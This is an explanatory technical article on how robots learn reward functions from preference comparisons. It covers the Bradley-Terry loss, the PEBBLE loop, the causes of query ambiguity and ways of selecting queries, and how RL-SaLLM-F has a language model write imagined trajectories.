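# Generating robot trajectories with language and vision models for clearer preference comparisons and better reward learning

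## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a robot a task without anyone writing a score for it. A rater looks at two short stretches of the robot's behaviour and says which is better. A training program uses many of these answers to fit a reward function, which gives a number to each moment of behaviour. The robot then practises until its behaviour scores highly. The method needs many comparisons, and a sizeable share of them are hard to answer.

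Large pretrained language and vision models can compare trajectories in a person's place and generate new ones that make the comparisons clearer. Two recent systems do both. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents RL-SaLLM-F, in which a language model writes an improved version of a trajectory the robot has produced. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) generates trajectories by running programs that a language model has written.

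### Why rewards are hard to write

At each time step, a robot is in some state (for example, the positions of its gripper and the object in front of it) and takes an action. A trajectory is the sequence of these states and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a reward after every action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

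Somebody has to write the function that produces those rewards. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses the example of opening a door. The simplest reward is sparse, which means the robot gets a point only when the door is open. But a robot that moves at random hardly ever opens a door, so nearly every attempt earns zero and gives no hint of what to change. A dense reward gives credit for partial progress, but the designer has to combine the door's angle, the gripper's distance from the handle and whatever else matters into a single number, and the robot may find a way to score well without opening the door.

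In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's reward. It reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it on 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both.

For some tasks, it is unclear how a designer would write the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not for a robot whose body is very unlike ours. People can still recognise good behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues found that they gave much more consistent answers when comparing two clips than when scoring one.

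### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

Early systems that learned from preferences worked in small settings, often with hand-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied preference learning to deep neural networks, and later work has largely kept their method.

The reward model is a network that takes a state and an action and returns a number, $\hat r(s,a)$. For a segment $A$, add up the numbers over its time steps and write the sum as $R(A)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two such sums into a predicted preference:

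$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the rater prefers $A$ to $B$. It depends only on the difference between the sums, much as the predicted result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' Elo ratings.

Suppose the sums are 3.0 and 2.9. The difference is 0.1, and the formula gives 52.5%, which is close to a coin toss. The formula gives 95.3% for sums of 3.0 and 0.

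Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y_A \log P[A \succ B] + y_B \log P[B \succ A]\,\big]$$

If the rater chose $A$, then $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$. If the rater chose $B$, the values swap. If the rater judged the two equally good, both values are one half. A pair that the rater could not compare is excluded from the data.

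For the pair at 3.0 and 0, the loss is 0.05 if the rater picks the first segment and 3.05 if the rater picks the second, so a surprising answer produces a much larger loss. For the pair at 3.0 and 2.9, the loss is 0.64 or 0.74, so it barely depends on the answer. Answers to near-ties can still do harm, because an arbitrary answer moves the reward model in an arbitrary direction. Training raises the chosen segment's sum relative to the other's, and it does so most strongly where the prediction was unsure or wrong.

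Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. This assumption lowers the 95.3% to 90.7% and reduces the effect of a single mistake on the learned reward.

In two of the papers, the printed loss does not match the definition of the labels. In Wang and colleagues' loss, the label for "A preferred" multiplies the log-probability that $B$ is preferred. Taken literally, that would train the reward model to favour the loser of every comparison. Their robots did learn the tasks, so the error is presumably in the typesetting and not in the code. Tu and colleagues' text defines a label of 1 as a win for the first segment, but their loss treats it as a win for the second.

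### The PEBBLE loop

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what it was trained on, and the robot's behaviour changes as it learns. Training therefore has to alternate between fitting the reward model and improving the policy. RL-SaLLM-F and PRIMT both build on PEBBLE's version of this loop.

1. **Explore.** Before anyone answers a question, the robot trains on a substitute reward for novelty: the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited. An untrained policy only twitches, and a rater can say little about twitching.
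2. **Query.** At regular intervals the program draws pairs of segments from the replay buffer, the store of the robot's past experience, and puts them to the rater. It can draw at random, or pick pairs on which several reward models disagree, or pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%.
3. **Fit the reward.** The program trains the reward model on all the answers so far, using the loss above.
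4. **Relabel.** It goes back through the whole replay buffer and replaces every old reward with the new model's number.
5. **Update the policy.** A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains the policy on the relabelled experience, and the loop returns to the querying step.

PEBBLE keeps the robot's old experience and relabels it with rewards from the current reward model. Christiano and colleagues had used training algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because rewards computed under an earlier reward model are out of date. This avoids outdated rewards but discards experience that could be reused. In a test on a simulated four-legged walker with 1,400 queries, relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

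Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly, because the early comparisons had covered only part of what mattered.

Most of this research runs in simulation, on tasks from three suites. MetaWorld, which *Meta-World* (2019) introduced and *Meta-World+* (2025) revised, has 50 manipulation tasks for a Sawyer robot arm, such as opening a drawer. ManiSkill has often harder manipulation tasks, such as stacking one cube on another or pushing a peg into a hole in the side of a box. Balance and walking tasks usually come from the DeepMind Control suite and use simple bodies such as a one-legged hopper. The tasks come with reward functions hand-written by experts. In preference-learning experiments, researchers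 hide this reward from the robot and use it afterwards to grade the result.

### People, scripts and models as raters

The rater can be a person, a program or a pretrained model, and results from one kind of rater may not hold for another.

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task and showed them clips one to two seconds long. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers were 50 to 100% as useful as the same number of error-free answers from a program. On one task, which used a four-legged "ant" robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. These results are encouraging, though each learning curve for human answers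 comes from a single run.

Later human tests have often been small, with raters who knew the system well. In PEBBLE, the researchers rated one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour per experiment, and 50 of their answers were enough to teach a simulated hopper a backflip. The raters in *CLARIFY* (2025) were also the researchers, who judged 1.5-second segments and gave 20 to 100 labels per run. Such tests show that the method can work with human raters, but they are weaker evidence of how it would work with someone who has never seen the task. More recently, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has annotators watch two robot videos side by side and judge them on several criteria at once, which takes less time per label because each viewing yields several labels.

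In most of their experiments, researchers use a scripted teacher, a program with access to the benchmark's hidden reward. It adds up the true rewards in each of the two segments and picks the one with the larger sum. It answers instantly and costs nothing, and researchers use the same hidden reward to grade the final result.

Scripted answers are appealing because learning a reward can take so many comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh report that PEBBLE needed 25,000 queries to learn to open a drawer. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave PEBBLE 10,000 error-free scripted answers on two MetaWorld tasks. It reached 66% of the performance of a policy trained on the true reward at pressing a button, and 28% at sweeping an object into a target area. In a conference talk on PRIMT in December 2025, Wang and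 colleagues estimated that about 10,000 human comparisons and 84 hours were needed, but they did not show how they derived these figures. Their estimate implies about 30 seconds per answer, whereas at the pace of Christiano's contractors 10,000 answers would take 8 to 14 hours. The actual time depends on how long the clips are and how hard the choice is, but either estimate is too long to repeat for every task, method and random seed in a study.

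However, a teacher that never errs is a poor model of a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of scripted teachers with human failings. One flips 10% of its answers. Another gives more weight to the end of a segment, as a forgetful viewer might. Others choose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, declare a tie when the two segments' total rewards are close, or skip a pair when both segments are bad. The learning methods tested, including PEBBLE, did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly when some were wrong. Ties and skips did not cause this harm, and on the four-legged walker, a teacher that declared ties or skipped pairs was more useful than one that always picked a winner.

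RL-SaLLM-F and PRIMT use pretrained models as raters. In RL-SaLLM-F, a language model takes the two trajectories as lists of coordinates. PRIMT adds a vision-language model that processes selected frames. Tu and colleagues argue that a scripted teacher defeats the purpose of learning a reward from preferences, since a designer who already has the true reward doesn't need to learn one. That seems right, and a model rater avoids this problem because it doesn't need the true reward.

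But neither system trains with human raters. Both check their models' labels against a scripted teacher. When Wang and colleagues compare PRIMT with human feedback, they estimate the human cost and use the scripted teacher's performance. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about people, since a pair of trajectories that is clearer to a language model may not be clearer to someone watching a video.

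### Query ambiguity and credit assignment

Suppose the true rewards of two segments sum to 3.0 and 2.9. The error-free scripted teacher compares these sums, so it gets the pair right every time. A person who sees only two clips of an arm drifting past a button in slightly different ways cannot reliably tell which is better. This problem is called query ambiguity. It is worst early in training, when the policy is poor and all its trajectories are bad in much the same way. When Hejna and Sadigh collected preferences from real people, they found that pairs picked because the reward models disagreed about them often looked identical to the raters. The problem does not arise in experiments that use only an error-free scripted teacher.

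Credit assignment is the task of working out which time steps caused the preference, and it is difficult even when the rater makes no mistakes. Suppose the rewards in a winning segment of three steps sum to 3.0. The reward model could have given the steps 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the same prediction either way, so this one comparison cannot show which version is right. But the policy trains on the individual rewards, so the two versions would train it differently. More comparisons help, because the same states appear in winning and losing segments, but the method is short of comparisons. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes relating a verdict on a trajectory to its most relevant states and actions as a general challenge for the field. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward model that fails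 at credit assignment can leave the robot with the wrong behaviour even when the verdicts are reliable.

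## How to tell that comparisons are ambiguous

A comparison is usually ambiguous because both trajectories fail at the task, the two are nearly alike, or each is better on a different criterion. These causes need different remedies. Showing the rater a pair that differs more helps if the first two looked the same, but not if the rater doesn't know whether speed matters more than care.

### Three causes of ambiguity

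When both trajectories fail, the task description often gives the rater no way to rank them. If the task is to press a button, for example, the rater can tell success from failure but has no criterion for ranking two arms that never reach the button.

Near-identical trajectories are hard to compare even when the robot performs well. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a household robot learning how fast its user would like it to reach for a plate. At the start, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The question that would rule out the most possibilities compares two speeds on either side of the middle, such as 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, but nobody watching could tell those speeds apart.

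Conflicting criteria can make a comparison hard even when the trajectories look very different. In an example from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a robot arm moves toast onto a plate. In one trajectory, the arm picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. A rater can see exactly what happened in both and still have no good way to say which is better overall.

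A query from RL-SaLLM-F has the same problem in a simpler task. Tu and colleagues print the coordinates of two ten-step trajectories in which a simulated arm is supposed to press a button. The button is in a different place in each. The coordinates give the gripper's distance from the button, in the simulator's units:

| | Distance at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
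| Trajectory 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Trajectory 1 ends nearer its button but is moving away from it, while trajectory 2 ends further away but is getting closer. A rater who judges by final position would choose trajectory 1, and one who judges by direction of travel would choose trajectory 2. The task description doesn't determine which rater is right.

The language model chose trajectory 2 because it was approaching the button. However, its written reasoning wrongly described trajectory 2 as more closely aligned with the target, when that gripper is further from its button at every step. Both trajectories also fail, since neither gripper ends more than about 0.06 from where it began or gets near the button.

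### How accuracy falls as the choice gets harder

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge pairs of different difficulty. They measured difficulty by the gap between the two returns, where a return is the sum of the true rewards over a trajectory or segment. The researchers did the labelling themselves. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips, 60 pairs for each size of gap, and picked the better clip in each pair. Their answers agreed with the true reward less often as the gap shrank.

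*CLARIFY* describes a similar test in which the labellers could also skip a pair. The gaps in return were 300, 100 and 10 on two robot-arm tasks, and 30, 10 and 1 on a walking task. With larger gaps, the labellers answered more often and were right more often.

In both studies, the labellers knew the tasks and had instructions for breaking ties. For the walking task in *CLARIFY*, for example, they had to compare stability first, then movement, then posture. This ranking removes much of the conflict between criteria and follows the parts of the hidden reward. Someone without such instructions would probably agree with that reward less often.

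Vision-language models show the same pattern. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, took pairs of images from single demonstrations of a task and varied how many frames apart they were. They asked five models which image showed more progress and told them to be cautious. The averages were:

| Frames apart | Declined to choose | Correct when they chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
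| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

For the closest images, the models declined to judge three-quarters of the pairs and were wrong on more than a third of the rest. The rows for larger gaps cover fewer tasks, with only two of the four in the last row, so the mix of tasks may explain part of the change. But the trend holds within individual tasks, with a few small exceptions.

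These images came from demonstrations, where the robot is making progress. An untrained robot's trajectories are harder to judge. Tu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on the button-pressing task with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, in place of the scripted teacher. The policy stayed poor throughout training, and the model's labels matched the scripted teacher's 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random labels.

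The 58.2% probably makes the language model look somewhat worse than it was. The scripted teacher always picks a winner, however small the gap, so some disagreements involve pairs no sensible rater would separate. Still, the training program treats those labels like any others, and the robot did not learn the task from them.

### Why uncertain pairs can be the worst ones to ask about

One of PEBBLE's options asks about pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%, because those answers are the hardest to predict. This seems sensible when answers take a lot of effort to collect, but a prediction of 50% can mean two different things.

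Suppose that two reward functions are equally likely to be correct. For one pair of trajectories, the first function predicts a 95% chance that the rater will prefer the left-hand trajectory, and the second predicts 5%. For another pair, the chances are 55% and 45%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. But the rater's answer about the first pair would be strong evidence for one of the functions, while an answer about the second pair would provide little evidence, because the rater would choose almost at random under either function.

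Bıyık and colleagues use a standard formula from information theory to tell these cases apart. Let $Q$ be the pair, $q$ the rater's answer and $\omega$ the parameters of the reward function. The expected information from the answer is

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. The first term measures how unpredictable the rater's answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the rater's reward function. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from the rater's own difficulty in choosing.

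Both pairs in the example have a first term of 1 bit. For the 95/5 pair, the second term is 0.29, so an answer gives about 0.71 bits. For the 55/45 pair, the second term is 0.993, so an answer gives only about 0.007 bits. One answer about the 95/5 pair therefore gives as much information as roughly a hundred answers about the 55/45 pair.

Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with volume removal, a popular method meant to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. With two options, volume removal's score depends only on the average prediction, so it gives the two pairs in the example the same score. They also proved that showing the rater the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible volume removal score. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a more useful pair.

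They then tested both rules on people, 15 with simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule each came from. Participants found the questions chosen for information easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. This is good evidence, but the reward functions were simple weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features, and a neural reward model can be wrong in many more ways.

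*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) calls the information rule the state of the art for choosing queries. It also describes the objection that reducing uncertainty about the parameters may be the wrong aim if the parameters are not what ultimately matters. Two reward functions can have quite different parameters and still make the robot behave the same way.

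With neural reward models, researchers more often choose the pairs on which several models disagree most. In the example, this rule would correctly choose the 95/5 pair. But Mu and colleagues argue that in general it favours near-ties, which are the hardest pairs to judge. They assume that every model estimates a segment's return with random error of the same size. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the two returns are equal, so an error there changes the predicted preference most, and the models disagree most. If the true returns are equal, an error of one point either way moves the prediction between 27% and 73%. If they differ by three points, the same error moves it only between 88% and 98%.

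Real reward models make larger errors in some places than in others, so the argument shows only a tendency, but the experiments in *CLARIFY* support it. Their scripted teacher skipped any pair whose true rewards were too close, and the researchers counted the pairs it could answer. The plain baseline in the table has no disagreement rule and apparently draws pairs at random.

| Task | Plain baseline | Greatest disagreement |
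|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering a nail | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a target area | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 36% | 16% |

On every task, choosing by disagreement produced fewer answerable pairs than the baseline did.

The information formula can fail in a similar way, because it uses the reward models' predictions to estimate which pairs are hard to compare. Two models may make confident and opposite predictions about clips that look identical to a person. The formula then gives an estimate of 0.71 bits, but the rater can only guess, so the answer provides no information. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as accurate as its model of the rater.

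### Choosing clearer pairs

Before asking a rater about a pair, several methods try to predict whether the rater will be able to judge it. They differ mainly in what they base the prediction on.

In S-EPOA, the method of Mu and colleagues, the robot practises a range of behaviours, called skills, before any queries. Each skill has its own code, and training pushes the skills to differ enough that the code can be identified from the states the robot visits. A separate network predicts each skill's return under the current reward model. For every candidate pair, the program multiplies a score for the difference in predicted return between the two skills by a score for the disagreement among reward models. It selects the pair with the highest product for the next query.

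To test this, Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that answers at random when two trajectories have similar returns. On a running task with a two-legged walker, the teacher could tell apart 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement selection and 46% of those chosen by the method. On another running task, the share rose from 33% to 48%. With a four-legged robot, it rose by only two or three percentage points. Even in the best case, more than half of the method's queries were pairs that the teacher could not tell apart.

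The skills also take a long time to learn. The robot practised for 500,000 to a million steps, while PEBBLE explored for 9,000 in the same experiments. This practice improved the results even when the program chose pairs by disagreement instead, so some of S-EPOA's advantage comes from having more varied trajectories to choose from.

*CLARIFY* works with a fixed set of past trajectories and learns from the rater's skips. A network turns each trajectory segment into 16 numbers, which serve as its coordinates. Training moves two segments apart if the rater could choose between them and together if the rater skipped the pair. Another loss term takes two answered queries at a time and pulls the preferred segments towards each other and away from the rejected ones. The program can then use the distance between two new segments to estimate how likely the rater is to give a clear answer.

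The program samples pairs at random but favours the distances at which clear answers are common. On the four tasks in the table above, this raised the share of answerable pairs to between 47% and 76%. When the researchers tried simply taking the pairs most likely to be clear, success at turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%, probably because the chosen pairs were too much alike.

When the researchers rated pairs for the walking task themselves, they could answer 63% of the pairs that the new method chose and 53% of those chosen by disagreement. Their accuracy was 87% with the new method and 67% with disagreement. The new method's final policies had an average return of 421, compared with 266 for disagreement, which is a substantial improvement for the same number of labels. Both are far below the 830 of a policy trained on the true reward.

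SPEAR, by Wu and colleagues, is for vision-language models that may decline to answer. A small network uses features of the two images to predict the probability that the model will give a verdict, and keeps learning from each new response. SPEAR multiplies this probability by the pair's expected information, then picks a varied batch of high-scoring pairs.

On a drawer-opening task, Wu and colleagues compared SPEAR with RL-VLM-F, an earlier system that shows a vision-language model randomly chosen pairs of images. To reach a 30% success rate, RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries, of which the model left 55.5% unanswered. SPEAR needed 960, with 29.6% unanswered. That leaves 729 usable answers for RL-VLM-F and 676 for SPEAR, so SPEAR's usable answers were only slightly more valuable than those from random pairs. SPEAR needed fewer queries mostly because it asked fewer that the model would not answer,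 and the reduction cut the total time from 13.6 hours to 9.1.

Another experiment on the same task compared ways of choosing pairs. The final success rate was 14% with random choice, 21% with choice by information alone, 70% with choice by answerability alone, and 81% with both combined. The rater was a program that imitated the vision-language models, and it declined or erred more often when the true rewards were close. Results varied widely between runs, but the large gap between 21% and 70% suggests that whether the rater can answer matters more than how informative the answer would be.

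### Asking about one criterion at a time

None of these selection methods is designed for the toast problem. The two toast trajectories are easy to tell apart, so a predictor trained on visible differences could rate them as an excellent pair to ask about, even though the rater needs a better question.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators judge criteria such as speed, hygiene and plating quality separately, and for some tasks they write the criteria themselves. The reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion and returns a score for that criterion, so "fast" and "speed" do not need separate models. The policy then receives a target score for each criterion as part of its instructions. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 verdicts under 41 labels. Each verdict took a little over half as long as an overall judgement.

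The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. It succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 34% for a version that learned from a similar number of overall preferences. On the toast task, the success rates were 70% and 10%.

Some of this gain has little to do with ambiguity. One of the four tasks was to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the instructions specified, and a single overall preference can't express that. In a simulated task of putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order, the success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The case for separate criteria is strongest on tasks like plating toast, where good behaviour has several parts that can conflict.

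Separate criteria can also help when both trajectories fail. In the early rounds of a shorts-folding task, annotators mostly judged whether each fold had happened. Once the folds became reliable, they moved on to wrinkles and alignment. A rater who cannot say which failed attempt is better overall may still be able to say which one got the first fold right.

### When every stored trajectory is poor

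A selection method can only choose from trajectories the robot has already produced. If they all show an arm drifting around far from the button, even the clearest pair only lets a rater compare two kinds of drifting. The rater might answer confidently, but the answer would provide little information about how to press the button.

The experiments show how much selection depends on the stored trajectories. For several tasks, *CLARIFY* used better trajectories than an earlier study had, because every method would otherwise have failed with a teacher that skips close pairs. S-EPOA relies on its long practice phase. Wu and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since the robot needs a reward to produce behaviour worth comparing and needs comparisons to learn the reward. SPEAR gets round this by having a vision-language model write a rough reward function, which guides the robot until it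 stops improving. The robot then trains on the learned reward and mixes in random actions to keep its behaviour varied. On the drawer task, the success rate was 88% with both the rough reward function and the random actions, and about 25% without them.

### Signs to monitor

Outside a benchmark there is no true reward to check the answers against. A designer can still look for ambiguity in the answers themselves.

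The simplest sign of ambiguity is how often the rater declines to choose or calls the pair equal. A high rate early in training probably means both trajectories are bad, while a high rate late in training may mean both are good and there is little left to ask. Bıyık and colleagues suggest giving each question a cost and stopping when no remaining question is worth its cost.

They also treat "about equal" as a separate answer whose probability depends on the difference in reward. With the setting they used in simulation, the rater gives this answer 46% of the time when two trajectories are equally good and 10% of the time when their rewards differ by 3, so the answer carries information about the reward. Offering it also reduced the number of wrong answers from simulated raters.

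A model may rarely label pairs equal even when many of them are ambiguous. On a drawer-opening task, Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4o labeled 28.5% of pairs equal, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini labeled only 0.8% equal. But GPT-4o's labels were more accurate (80% correct, against 74%), so GPT-4o-mini was apparently guessing on pairs that GPT-4o labeled equal.

A rater that is guessing often changes its answer when it sees the same pair in the opposite order. Tu and colleagues use this test to filter out bad labels, and on four tasks GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 34 to 38% of pairs. A rater that guesses at random contradicts itself about half the time, so if all the contradictions on the button task (36.7% of pairs) came from random guessing, the model was guessing on about 73% of pairs. If it judged the rest correctly, it would be right about 63% of the time overall, which matches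 the 63.1% accuracy Tu and colleagues measured when they kept every label. The true share of guesses could be lower, because some models favour whichever option comes last, and such a model contradicts itself more than half the time when it is unsure.

The test does not detect every ambiguous pair. The model gave the same answer for the two button-pressing trajectories in both orders because it compared their direction of travel each time. A rater who applies one criterion consistently will pass the test, even if another reasonable rater would choose the other trajectory.

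**Disagreement between raters.** Disagreements appear when a second rater judges the same pairs. If two raters are each right with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Raters who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. Raters who are right 58.2% of the time, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's first labels, agree on 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement can be misleading if the raters share a bias, as two versions of the same model might.

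The two tests are most useful together. If raters contradict themselves when the order changes, the trajectories are probably too similar or too poor to judge. If each rater is consistent but they disagree with one another, they are more likely to be using different criteria. In that case, the designer should change the question before looking for better pairs.

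## Having a language model write a better trajectory

When every stored trajectory is poor, a language model can write a better one. In RL-SaLLM-F, the language model that compares two segments also writes a third, which should come closer to completing the task. Tu and colleagues call this an imagined trajectory because the robot never carries it out. It is added as rows of numbers to the data that trains the reward model.

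### From two poor segments to a better one

RL-SaLLM-F keeps PEBBLE's training loop and changes what happens at the querying step.

1. The program draws two segments from the robot's past experience and turns them into text. For each time step, the text gives the position of the gripper, how far it is open, the position of the object and the position of the target.
2. The language model receives a description of the task and both segments, reasons in writing and picks the better one. The program repeats the question with the order swapped and discards the label if the verdict changes.
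3. A second prompt gives the model the better segment and asks for one that does better still from the same initial state.
4. The program checks that the reply has the right number of steps and the right format, and converts it back into states.
5. The program stores the new segment and the one it came from as a pair, with the new segment as the winner.

Nobody judges the new pair. The program takes it for granted that the model has done what the prompt asked.

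This assumption is risky, but it has an advantage early in training. The label on a generated pair does not depend on the model's first judgments, which were right only 58% of the time on the button-pressing task. If the model mistakes the worse segment for the better one, the new segment only has to be better than the worse one, so its label is more likely to be correct.

The language model writes only states, without actions. It can do this because the reward model in RL-SaLLM-F scores states alone, whereas PEBBLE's scores a state together with an action. This makes the trajectory easier to write, since the language model has to describe only where things are and not the commands that moved them. But a reward based only on states cannot directly reflect a preference about actions, such as using less force.

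### A gripper that jumps

Tu and colleagues print one generated trajectory in full. It continues the button-pressing query from the previous section, where the language model preferred trajectory 2. In trajectory 2, the gripper started 0.51 from the button and ended 0.49 away. In the generated trajectory, the gripper starts in the same place and moves about 0.001 per step, then covers about 0.51 in a single step and reaches the button.

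The real arm was moving far more slowly. At the pace of the faster sampled gripper, it would need more than 70 steps to reach the button, but the segment has only ten. The jump still passes the program's check, which covers only length and format.

The language model could have written a more modest trajectory that would still have beaten trajectory 2, with the gripper heading straight for the button and ending 0.45 away. The arm could have followed that trajectory, but the method only requires the new trajectory to be better, even if the arm can't follow it.

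### When an impossible path does no harm

Tu and colleagues know that the generated trajectories can break the laws of physics, but argue that this does not matter. The robot never executes the trajectories, and no part of the system uses them to learn how objects move. They serve only to train the reward model, which Tu and colleagues assume is Markovian, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the current state and not on how the robot got there.

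As far as jumps are concerned, the Bradley-Terry formula supports them. Let $g_t$ be the states in the generated segment $G$ and $s_t$ the states in the sampled segment $S$. The predicted preference depends only on the difference

$$R(G) - R(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \big[\hat r(g_t) - \hat r(s_t)\big]$$

The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so shuffling the ten generated states would not change the prediction, the loss or the resulting update to the reward model. The formula also doesn't measure the distance between consecutive states, so it doesn't penalize a jump of 0.51.

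What the reward model learns from the pair depends on the states in it. In the button example, the two segments start in the same state and stay close together until the jump, so most of the terms nearly cancel. The main difference left is between the reward for having the gripper at the button and the reward for having it about half a unit away. To predict a 95% preference for the generated segment, the reward model needs a total difference of about 3, and nearly all of it has to come from there. The model therefore learns that the button is a good place for the gripper to be, which is correct and which it could not have learned from the robot's early experience.

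The pair is much less useful for the space in between. Before the jump, the generated gripper lags behind the sampled one, which gets 0.02 closer to the button by the end. Training raises the reward of every state in the winning segment and lowers the reward of every state in the losing one, so at these distances it slightly favours staying farther from the button. The effect is small because the states are so alike, and comparisons between real segments should correct it when their labels are right. But a reward that is high only at the button would leave the robot with the problem of a sparse reward. A neural network will often learn a reward that rises smoothly toward the button, though this pair doesn't force it to.

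The argument also depends on what counts as the current state. In Tu and colleagues' setup, each state includes the coordinates from the previous step, so a single state can contain a jump, with the gripper at the button now and half a unit away one step earlier. If the program takes the earlier coordinates from the preceding generated step, it trains the reward model to assign high reward to a state that the robot can never be in. Some of that reward will probably carry over to a gripper that reaches the button normally, because most of the numbers are the same, but this depends on how the network generalises and the Markov assumption does not guarantee it.

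Impossible states are a bigger worry than impossible moves. For example, a generated trajectory might show a drawer sliding open while the gripper hangs in the air beside it. The open drawer should get a high reward and the gripper's position should not, but both appear in the preferred segment. This comparison alone doesn't show which of them made the segment better. If the reward model assigns a high reward to the gripper's position, the robot may learn to hover beside the drawer without opening it.

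A generated path can also teach the robot a route it can't follow. Suppose a low wall stands between the gripper and the button, and the language model writes a straight path through it. The states inside the wall do little harm because the robot never visits them. But the robot can reach the states just in front of the wall, which appear in the winning segment, while the states above the wall, where it has to go, appear only in losing segments or not at all. A robot trained on enough of these pairs could end up pressed against the wall.

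Several MetaWorld tasks have versions with a wall in the way, but Tu and colleagues tested RL-SaLLM-F on eight tasks that include none of these. Their experiments therefore test the argument in conditions where it is likely to hold.

### Results on eight tasks

The tasks were pressing a button, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, opening a door, unlocking a door, opening a window, pulling up a handle and reaching a position. The simulator placed everything at random at the start of each attempt. An attempt succeeded only if the robot reached the goal and held it until the end.

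Each run lasted 500,000 steps and had a budget of 2,000 queries, in batches of 20. Segments were ten steps long. Tu and colleagues used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini as the language model and averaged results over five random seeds. For reference, they also trained PEBBLE with an error-free scripted teacher and the same query budget, and soft actor-critic directly on the hidden reward. They did not expect to beat either, since both use information that RL-SaLLM-F doesn't have.

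Overall, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE. It did better on the button-pressing and drawer-opening tasks, where its success rate matched that of the policy trained on the hidden reward. It learned more slowly than PEBBLE on some other tasks, and Tu and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels.

It is odd that RL-SaLLM-F could beat PEBBLE on any task, because PEBBLE's labels came from the scripted teacher itself, while the language model's labels disagreed with that teacher more than a quarter of the time on the button task. The generated trajectories probably explain this. Early in training, PEBBLE's error-free labels compared only poor segments, while RL-SaLLM-F also had examples of a gripper at the button. Tu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the benchmark's hidden reward is a worse guide to the task than a judgement based on the goal. The comparison is also not quite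 even, because RL-SaLLM-F appears to get the generated pairs in addition to the 2,000 queries.

Tu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing one at a time on four tasks. Without the generated pairs, success rates were poor. With only the generated pairs and no verdicts on real segments, the robot's performance often improved quickly and then became unstable.

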